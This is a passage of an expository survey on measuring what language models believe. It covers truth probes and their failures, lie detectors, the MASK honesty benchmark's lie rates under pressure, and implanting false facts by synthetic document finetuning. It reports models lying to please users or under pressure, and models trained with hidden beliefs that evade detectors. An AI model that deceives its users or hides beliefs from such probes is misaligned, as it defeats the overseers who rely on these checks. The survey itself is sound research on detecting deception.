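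The model also has to make a fresh estimate in each separate conversation, because it can't see its earlier answers. Even within a conversation, models may not keep track of a choice they haven't stated. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, 2 and so on. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions would add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was less than 0.05. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085, but its total fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

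Huang and colleagues conclude that models work out a plausible answer from the visible text instead of consulting a stored choice. This matters less for a patient's diagnosis than for a secret number, because the patient's profile is still available and a model can reach the same estimate from it again. If belief is a stable disposition to answer and choose in certain ways, a model can hold a belief even if it makes a fresh estimate each time. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, researchers would still have to show that the model uses the same internal representation in its reports and its decisions, which the sixteen answers can't establish.

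Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one conversation also matters when a model is accused of lying. A high z doesn't show what the model believed in an earlier conversation where it denied the claim, because its reasoning there may have led to a different estimate. To judge whether the denial was a lie, a researcher would have to branch that conversation just before the denial and ask the model how probable the claim is.

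## Truth probes: belief, or something that goes along with it

Researchers looking for a single internal state behind a model's reports and decisions usually train a probe to tell true statements from false ones. They hope this truth probe works by detecting whether the model itself treats each statement as true.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, started with 6,084 statements on six topics, roughly half of them true. For five topics, they took true statements from reference tables, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and made false ones by substituting the value from another row. For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, which human annotators checked. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer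 before. Azaria and Mitchell fed each statement to a model and recorded 4,096 activations from one layer. They then trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that the statement was true from these activations alone.

The probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements about cities look like. On the best layer of OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, accuracy averaged 71 per cent and ranged from 61 per cent for animals to 81 per cent for cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54 per cent with BERT, an older language model. BERT is a useful control because a probe that needed only the wording should have done about as well with it. OPT-6.7b also scored 54 per cent when it was asked directly after being shown a few labelled examples.

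Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simpler probe. They average the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻), and take the difference as the direction of truth:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the activations for a new statement minus the overall average, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction θ is then (2, −1). A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) differs from the overall average of (2, 1.5) by (0.5, −0.5), so θ · x is 1.5 and the probe gives the statement a 0.82 probability of being true.

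Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the line that best separates the two groups. Marks and Tegmark point out that this line can tilt to compensate for another feature that varies in the data, and its direction then differs from the one along which the model stores truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers can label only what they already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last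 word. Finally, it adjusts a probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first term penalizes inconsistency, so it is 0.64 for a probe that gives 0.9 to both texts and 0 for one that gives 0.9 and 0.1. But it is also 0 for a probe that gives 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes low confidence and is 0.25 for that probe. The second term would not work alone, since a probe could reduce it to 0 by giving 0 to both texts. Together, the terms favour probes that put one text of each pair near 1 and the other near 0. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

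The loss doesn't use truth labels, so it can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50 per cent the lowest possible score. Across five models, their probe averaged 71.2 per cent, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. In UnifiedQA, the one model that this clearly misled, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while their probe's went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. At least in that model, the probe wasn't just detecting the answer the model was about to give.

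Even a successful probe of this kind wouldn't measure strength of belief, because training pushes its outputs toward 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. Outputs of 0.6 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), who later proposed the four criteria, conclude in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such a probe could at best find all-or-nothing beliefs.

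### Four properties that coincide

Probe results are open to the same competing interpretations as the toy ratings. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is true, plausible, widely accepted and presumably believed by a capable model, so a probe for any of these four properties would be highly accurate on a list of such statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that training with labels makes the problem hard to avoid. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence, which rules out "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Dropping the labels doesn't help, because the mixed property "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency term as well as truth does. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

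A probe can also track truth without tracking what the model believes, and its accuracy would not reveal the difference. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster who is always right about the stock market by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts use only the uncle's information, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes and acts on when he buys shares. A probe stands in the same relation to the model, because it is trained to match the labels using the activations in whatever way works best.

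### Negated sentences, random words and Alice's opinions

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on statements containing "not". Probes trained on topics other than scientific facts correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the scientific statements, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 37 to 41 per cent of the time. Accuracy below 50 per cent suggests that the probes had found something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

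Contrast-consistent search did no better on the same material. The probes had a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50 and 57 per cent. In the last layer, their output averaged 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", despite the subtraction meant to prevent this.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that this weakness is general. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, there is a probe with zero loss that tracks only that feature. In this example, the probe gives 1 and 0 to the pair when the number is even, and 0 and 1 when it is odd. The proof doesn't show that training would produce such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what training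 does produce.

In one experiment, they asked the model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of its probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a second, each prompt included the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes predicted her randomly assigned opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a third, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion of the text, but explained that she classifies texts correctly except when they are about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, though two simpler methods that don't use labels stayed accurate.

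Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the explicit-opinion experiment may instead have detected only whether the word attributed to Alice matched the word at the end of the prompt. That would still count against reading the probe as a measure of belief, but the result would be weaker evidence that the model represents what Alice thinks. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the reviews was still in the activations, and the rule for finding it failed.

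### Later tests of negation, topic and context

How well a truth probe handles negation depends partly on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on plain statements about cities. They scored the probes by AUROC, the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one gets the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. An early layer may represent little more than the association between Paris and France, which would make "Paris is not in France" look true to the probe.

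The choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had read layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the model matters more than the probe, and tests this on Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. According to Poulis and colleagues, it found that probes generalized well to simple logical variations and less well to harder question sets. However, the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success on negated statements, so a probe scoring 0.55 would pass. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse when the model had to count cities on a list or work through several steps of arithmetic.

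Probes fail more seriously when the context changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, including empirical and logical truth. But the probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, which a model tells to please the user, and lies in contexts that reverse the usual expectations about honesty.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provide the most direct discriminant evidence. They gave three models 15 personas that deny established facts, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers from the personas and from the ordinary assistant. A probe could separate these answers by noticing which prompt came before them, so the researchers also placed both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt. Many of the eight existing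 probes they tested then failed. To find out what the probes were following, von Klinski and colleagues built three further tests in which truth and a rival property point in opposite directions.

| Rival property | How the test opposes it to truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | A scoring rule rewards false answers and the examples in the prompt follow it, so the model expects another false answer |
| A persona's belief | The prompt assigns a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so |
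| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate answers are "(13)" and "[11]" |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Several were trained on data in which a prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that if a model always gives the answer its context prescribes, training on those answers can't separate truth from the prescribed answer. Testing the probe on more data of the same kind won't show which of the two it detects.

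### What changing the activations adds

The evidence so far shows only what a probe can extract. If the model uses the direction the probe found, moving its activations along that direction should change what it does.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where changing LLaMA-2-13B's activations would affect whether it called a statement true or false. They gave the model a list of statements marked TRUE or FALSE, ending with the unmarked statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced some of its activations with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations over the statement's last word and full stop strongly affected the answer. They added the truth direction θ at those positions to see whether the model would call a false statement true. They learned the direction from statements about cities and tested it on statements about Spanish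 vocabulary, such as the claim that "fruta" means "goat".

They measured success as the share of the gap between false and true statements that the change closed. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE averages 0.80 for true statements and −0.60 for false ones. If adding θ raises the average for false statements to 0.59, it closes 1.19 of a gap of 1.40, or 85 per cent. A direction learned from plain and negated statements about cities did close 85 per cent of the gap when added to false statements, and 97 per cent when subtracted from true ones. A direction found by logistic regression on the same data closed only 33 and 52 per cent, respectively, although the two probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. A probe's accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the model uses what the probe detects.

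But a control in the same experiment shows why an effect on output isn't proof of belief. Marks and Tegmark took text with no factual content and ended it with either the most likely next word or the hundredth most likely. A probe trained to tell the two apart did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements. Yet adding its direction closed 70 per cent of the gap for false statements. They suggest this happened because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements. Making a sentence seem more probable may be enough to make the model call it true.

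The output in this experiment was also a single word, and the marked examples had shown the model which word was needed. The direction might represent only a verdict that the model uses for this exercise, whereas a changed belief should affect the model's output on other tasks, as in the record-player test. An effect on output also doesn't show whose belief the model is using. When a model plays a flat-earther, editing its representation of what flat-earthers think should change its answers too.

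### How far better training data answers the objection

Defenders of probes reply that these failures come from narrow training data, and that researchers can rule out other explanations by training on data that breaks the correlations behind them. Marks and Tegmark use negation as an example. If a model represents both truth and close association, the two agree on "Paris is in France" and disagree on "Paris is not in France", so a probe trained on both kinds of sentence can't rely on association. In their experiments, adding opposite statements to the training data improved accuracy on other datasets. They also argue that plausibility isn't the whole explanation. Among negated statements about cities, the more probable ones tended to be false (a correlation of −0.63). The probe for probable text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflicted, while larger models'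 truth probes generally still worked on new datasets.

Recent results support the reply for the rivals that researchers thought to include. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced the fragility of deception probes on Gemma 3 models to narrow training data. Adding varied styles of text raised average AUROC to about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. A probe trained on all the domains in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did well on all of them, including the lies that narrower probes missed. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a simple probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three of their tests, though its passes on likelihood and persona belief are more impressive because the compliance test closely resembles the training.

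A probe that works on familiar kinds of conflict may not work on new ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney first checked that the models held these beliefs, using their written reasoning and new tasks. Detectors that worked on models merely told to lie, including two activation probes, did much worse on these models. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

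Two of the original rival explanations also remain, popular opinion and factual accuracy. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from what is commonly believed, and none of the three tests by von Klinski and colleagues addresses popular opinion. Those tests can't separate truth from the model's belief either. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, which they check by sampling five answers. They then discard every question the assistant gets wrong. This makes sense for detecting lies about things the model knows, but factual accuracy could still explain every pass.

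The discarded questions would make a better test of belief. Suppose a model consistently places a small town in the wrong country, a mistake few people share, and consistently rejects the popular myth about lightning. A probe that rates the mistake true and the myth false is tracking neither the facts nor majority opinion. If the probe rates the mistake false, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have better information than it expresses. Burns and colleagues hoped to find such cases. Researchers would then have to ask the model to plan a trip to the town and see which country it books the flight to. Such mistakes are hard to collect in large numbers, but researchers can create them by training a model on invented facts.

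## The MASK honesty benchmark: a score that depends on a belief measure

To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, so counting a model's lies requires measuring its beliefs. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to do both on a large scale in *The MASK Benchmark*, and AI companies now report the scores when they release models. They ask a model about a fact in a neutral setting, then put it under pressure to say something false about that fact, and count a lie if the two answers conflict. They wanted to separate honesty from knowledge, because earlier tests of "truthfulness" mostly reward knowing the facts, so a well-informed liar could do well on them.

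### From two answers to a lie

Each of the 1,500 items has a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent, and the correct answer. It also has a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. The items fall into six types, and Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, gives each type's share of the 500 items that the developers keep private.

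| Item type | Share | What the model faces |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 20.6% | A situation that rewards misstating a widely documented fact |
| Situation-provided facts | 27% | Private facts in its instructions, and encouragement to tell the user something else |
| Doubling down | 11% | A question about a falsehood it has already told |
| Fabricated statistics | 8.4% | A reason to invent or alter a number |
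| Continuations | 20.6% | A draft that contains falsehoods and needs finishing |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | A request for misinformation |

To measure a model's belief about a yes-or-no proposition, MASK asks the direct question three times. If the answers agree, it asks two related questions once each. A model that says three times that the San Diego Zoo has no living woolly mammoths should also say, for example, that mammoths are extinct. MASK counts the model as having a belief only if all five answers are consistent. Otherwise, nothing the model says under pressure on that item can count as a lie. For numerical propositions, MASK asks only the direct question, three times. It asks no belief questions about situation-provided facts because the instructions already contain them, so on more than a quarter of the private items it assumes that the model believes what it was told.

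Another language model reads each response and records which answer it commits to, and a program compares those answers. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the pipeline's in 86.4 per cent of cases. This agreement rate measures how well the pipeline reads text, and it would be the same even if a model's neutral answers had nothing to do with its beliefs.

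Lying also requires intending the audience to accept the falsehood. Ren and colleagues build that intention into the scenarios and don't check separately that the model has it. The assumption that it does is weakest where the prompt openly asks for a position that contradicts the model's belief, as about half of the disinformation prompts do. Those items may mostly measure the model's willingness to write what a user tells it to.

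### Lie rates and missing beliefs

Across the models tested, lie rates ranged from 13.1 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. The official honesty score is 100 minus the lie rate, so evasive replies and missing beliefs both count in the model's favour.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Official honesty score | Honest share of definite cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 | 64% |
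| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5 | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that was right about only 23 per cent of the propositions, has the best official score in the study because it evaded or lacked a consistent belief on nearly three quarters of the items. It lied on about half of the rest.

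A reader of the LessWrong announcement, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, proposed using the last column as the score. The reply was that both versions are valid, but that dropping different items for different models might make the comparison unfair, and that a model that always evades should get a lie rate of zero. This is reasonable for evasions, but for missing beliefs it means that a model's score improves when the benchmark fails to measure what the model believes.

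The choice also affects one of the study's main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). The relationship weakened when Ren and colleagues dropped the items without a belief. It disappeared when they also counted an item as a lie if the model lied in any of ten runs. In the announcement, they say they are confident only that honesty does not improve with scale.

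Newer models score much higher. On the private items, Scale Labs gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 72 and Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning, 95. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists 95.4 for that model and 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores from different companies may not be comparable. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the MASK dataset, while its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a "modified version" of it. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI, uses what it calls "MASK-Rectified". SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records a correction to its MASK results, made five days after the card first appeared.

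### The argument that the answers are beliefs

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues explain why they think their procedure finds beliefs. They acknowledge that people disagree about whether models have beliefs, but they cite evidence that models represent the world internally, such as a network trained on Othello moves that keeps track of the board. They also cite evidence that a model which has stored a fact uses it across many prompts, and they report that larger models pass their consistency checks more often. They argue that a model whose answers are this consistent has a belief that a later statement can contradict.

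Agreement across three repetitions is evidence of reliability, and the related questions add some evidence from internal structure. The measure could have failed these tests, since large models could have answered inconsistently. But the rival constructs predict the same results. Larger models know more (accuracy and computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87), and facts are consistent with one another, so a measure of accuracy would also pass more often in larger models.

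An answer the model was trained to give would also pass the consistency check. Suppose a company trains its assistant to say that the company's battery is safe. The assistant says so three times, and when asked, it agrees that the battery needs no recall and can travel in an aircraft hold. MASK records a belief that the battery is safe. If a pressure prompt then gets the assistant to call the battery dangerous, MASK records a lie, although the statement under pressure may be closer to what the model would act on. Obedience is a similar problem, because the neutral questions always come with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Consistent answers may show only what the model predicts a helpful assistant would say.

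Ren and colleagues also checked MASK's verdicts against GPT-4o's own reports, by following up its statements with a prompt meant to remove the pressure and recording whether it admitted to having lied. Its reports matched the verdicts in 83.6 per cent of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lying. About 67 per cent of those cases were lies, so a model that always confessed would match at about that rate. The higher match rate is some convergent evidence for the verdicts, but the two methods overlap, since asking a model without pressure whether its statement was honest is much like asking it the belief question again.

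### How belief errors change the lie rate

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no statements under pressure and 200 of them are lies. The belief measure misreads its belief on 10 per cent of items, regardless of whether it is lying. With only two possible answers, a misread belief is the opposite of the real one, so it makes a lie look honest and an honest statement look like a lie. The count then includes 180 of the 200 lies and 80 of the 800 honest statements. That makes 260, for a measured lie rate of 26 per cent instead of 20. For a true lie rate L and an error rate e,

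measured rate = L(1 − e) + (1 − L)e = L + e(1 − 2L)

A researcher who knew e could correct the score: (0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.20. But to learn e, she needs items where she knows the model's belief without relying on the measure.

Errors of this kind can create a difference between two equally honest models. If both lie 20 per cent of the time, but the belief measure is wrong on 2 per cent of items for one and 15 per cent for the other, their measured lying rates are 21 and 29 per cent. With 500 items each, that gap would be statistically significant on a standard test. The errors can also reverse a ranking. A model that lies 25 per cent of the time, measured with a 2 per cent error rate, has a measured lying rate of 26 per cent and looks more honest than the model that lies 20 per cent of the time but is measured at 29.

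The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to lying. In the first example, the measured lying rate would be 10 per cent if all 100 misread beliefs belonged to lies, and 30 per cent if they all belonged to honest statements. Errors concentrated among lies are plausible for a model that gives the same insincere answer in both settings, because MASK would record that answer as honest.

MASK's consistency rule should remove most accidental errors, since a slip would have to recur in every answer to get through. Random misreadings would make even a perfectly honest model appear to lie as often as the misreadings occur, so Mythos Preview's lie rate of 4.6 per cent suggests that they are rare on items where it made a definite statement. But neither the rule nor a high score can reveal an error that repeats in every answer.

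### Whether a low rating echoes the instruction

One error that can recur is mistaking a model's obedience for its belief. If a prompt tells a model to answer incorrectly and then asks how likely its answer is to be correct, a low rating may only reflect the instruction. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, tested this with three models on 334 MASK items and two other sets of scenarios. The models answered under several sets of instructions, some of which asked for a false answer, and rated the probability that each answer was correct on a ten-step scale. A separate model read the reasoning, the answer and the correct answer, and flagged deception. Asad and colleagues then showed each flagged answer to the model that had written it, in a new conversation containing only the question and the answer, and asked it to rate the answer again.

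On one set, of ethical choices between two options, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B rated the false answers they were told to give at 0.05 to 0.07 with the instruction present. In the fresh conversation without it, they rated them at about 0.05, the lowest value the scale allows. On MASK and the third set, removing the instruction raised nearly all the average ratings by 0.06 to 0.16, but the averages stayed between 0.07 and 0.27. The instruction therefore explains part, but not most, of why the ratings were low on those two sets.

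The tests that didn't ask models for falsehoods are closer to MASK's own design. In fresh conversations, Qwen gave an average of 0.16 to its deceptive answers to MASK items and 0.77 to its other answers. GLM-4.7-Flash gave averages of 0.29 and 0.78.

The instruction had a much larger effect on answers that the separate model didn't flag, for instance because the model being tested had refused or labelled its answer as wrong. Qwen's average ratings for these ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 in the original conversation and from 0.47 to 0.94 in the fresh one. This is a good reason to ask about beliefs in a separate conversation, as MASK does.

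A fresh conversation still doesn't guarantee a good measure. Asad and colleagues also recorded the probability each model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. GLM gave probabilities between 0.57 and 0.89 for deceptive answers that it had rated between 0.17 and 0.56. The researchers consider the probability unreliable for GLM, and they may be right, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is at fault.

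Accuracy is also a rival explanation, because deceptive answers are usually false. To test this, Asad and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of these models gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87, so the ratings don't depend only on whether an answer is true. But the training may have changed what the models believe, or it may only have taught them to give false answers and rate them highly.

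### What each use of the score requires

A ranking of models can be correct despite a fair amount of error, as long as the error affects every model equally. If the error rate is 10 per cent for every model, the measured differences in lie rates are a fifth smaller than the true ones, but the order stays the same. Anyone who publishes a ranking therefore needs evidence that the belief measure works about equally well on each model and finds a belief about equally often. The table of scores suggests that it finds beliefs at very different rates in small and large models.

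Whether a model passes a fixed limit depends on its score, not just its rank among other models. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on LessWrong, xAI set itself a limit of 50 per cent dishonesty on MASK, and a week later announced a coding model with a rate of 71.9 per cent. Random misreadings of a model's beliefs can't move a yes-or-no lie rate across that limit, because they pull every rate towards 50 per cent. Missing beliefs can lower a rate from above the limit to below it. For example, a model that has beliefs on 70 per cent of items and lies on 60 per cent of those gets a lie rate of 42 per cent across all items and passes.

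xAI lowers a model's reward in training when another model judges its behaviour harmful, and deception is one of the behaviours assessed. Such training could reduce the number of lies MASK counts by teaching the model to keep to its neutral answer under pressure. It could also do so by changing the neutral answer to match the false statement, or by making that answer too inconsistent to count as a belief. A company that trains towards the score and reports an improvement should therefore show that the neutral answers stayed the same.

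Accusing a model of a specific lie requires the most evidence. In the invented example, 80 of the 260 apparent lies were honest statements, so 31 per cent of accusations based on the measure alone would be wrong. Testing more items would make the estimate of the overall rate more precise, but it would not make any single accusation more reliable. That would require evidence from the conversation in which the model made the statement.

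## Implanted facts: measuring beliefs whose origin is known

A researcher can try to implant beliefs in a model so that she knows what it believes without relying on the measure she is testing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested how deeply the model believed each one.

One of the false facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. This sets up a known-groups test, because the altered copy of the model should favour 450 and the original should favour 350. A high score for 450 can't reflect accuracy or majority belief, two explanations that the truth-probe studies could not rule out, because 450 is neither the correct temperature nor the one most people believe is correct. The score could still reflect plausibility, because training on thousands of texts about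 450-degree cakes makes such sentences more probable, or obedience, because a model may treat a fact in its prompt as an instruction. The researcher also knows what she exposed the model to, but not what it came to believe.

### Three ways to implant a fact

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true, then tried three methods of implanting the fact.

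The simplest method was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions given to a model before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one.

The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's parameters directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for cakes. It works on single short statements, so each description had to be split into many of them, which may partly explain its poor results.

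The third was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated documents that treat the claim as true. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The implanted facts fall into four classes of plausibility. The most plausible facts concern events after the model's training data ends, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The next class is false versions of events the model could have read about, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. "Subtle" facts are technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" facts contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity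 follows an inverse-cube law.

The first class provides a weak known-groups test. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, and in the false versions these events did not happen. The original model therefore often rated the false version as more likely too.

### Which method passes which test

The tests of belief depth cover generality, robustness and internal representation. To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the fact but don't mention it. For the cake fact, these might include writing code for a smart oven, advising on safety in a commercial bakery, or roughly estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.

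To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

To test internal representation, they trained a standard truth probe on simple statements that assign a thing to a category, such as company, artist or plant. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original answer as false.

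| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, indirect questions and estimates | Mostly passes; weaker on egregious facts in tasks | Fails | Mostly passes; weaker on egregious facts in tasks |
| Warning that it was trained on something false | Large drop | Fails | Small drop |
| Finding errors in a text that contains the fact | Usually rejects the fact | Fails | Passes, except on the least plausible facts |
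| Four-turn debate | Often gives way | Fails | Passes on most facts |
| Standard truth probe | Passes, except on egregious facts | Performs poorly | Passes, except on egregious facts |
| Stricter probe (8B model) | Probe detects most falsehoods | Probe detects most falsehoods | Probe misses only the most plausible falsehoods |

Kansas voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, but one implanted fact was that they approved it. After the warning about false training, the prompted model gave the real result, while the SDF model still said voters had approved the amendment.

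The prompted model's pass on the standard probe is therefore hard to interpret. The probe may follow whatever the context treats as true, as some probes did in the persona tests, or the prompt may have changed the model's belief until someone challenged it. An example in Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, supports the second possibility. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Because a prompted model is not a clear case of disbelief, a validation study that used one as its comparison group might count a probe's correct result as an error.

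Slocum and colleagues also compared SDF with telling a model to pretend that a false fact was true. The pretending model did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its answers. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it asserted the subtle facts and the false versions of past events much less often than the SDF models did. This is the study's best evidence against obedience as the explanation, because the risk of harm gave a model reason to stop pretending, and the SDF models still used the false facts.

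Beliefs are supposed to change in response to good evidence, so resistance to challenge isn't enough to show belief. SDF models did shift toward the true facts when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of them. But the original model shifted about as far toward the false facts when the search returned the false account. The implanted facts therefore respond to evidence much as the model's ordinary knowledge does, though this may only mean that models readily follow authoritative text.

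Direct questions alone can fail to distinguish models that differ in how well they apply an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues held the number of training documents at 40,000 and varied how much they differed from one another. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but was much worse at applying the fact to related matters.

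### A stricter probe, and what it detects

The standard probe learned from ordinary facts, so it could show only that the implanted facts broadly resemble true ones. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any consistent difference between the two. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included the implanted true facts so that the probe wouldn't treat every recently trained fact as false.

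The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers left out the implanted true facts, the probe identified more of the falsehoods about earlier events, which suggests that SDF leaves traces unrelated to truth.

Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They broke the probe down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, to find out what it was detecting. Some features responded to false claims or hypothetical scenarios, which would be relevant to belief, but others separated the normal from the unusual. The generated documents contained many more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have been detecting their style.

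The reverse inference is just as uncertain. A linear probe can detect only one kind of difference, and the model had little reason to reject a plausible claim about an event it had never read about. The probe may miss such claims because the model believes them, or because the model represents recent news in much the same way whether or not it accepts it.

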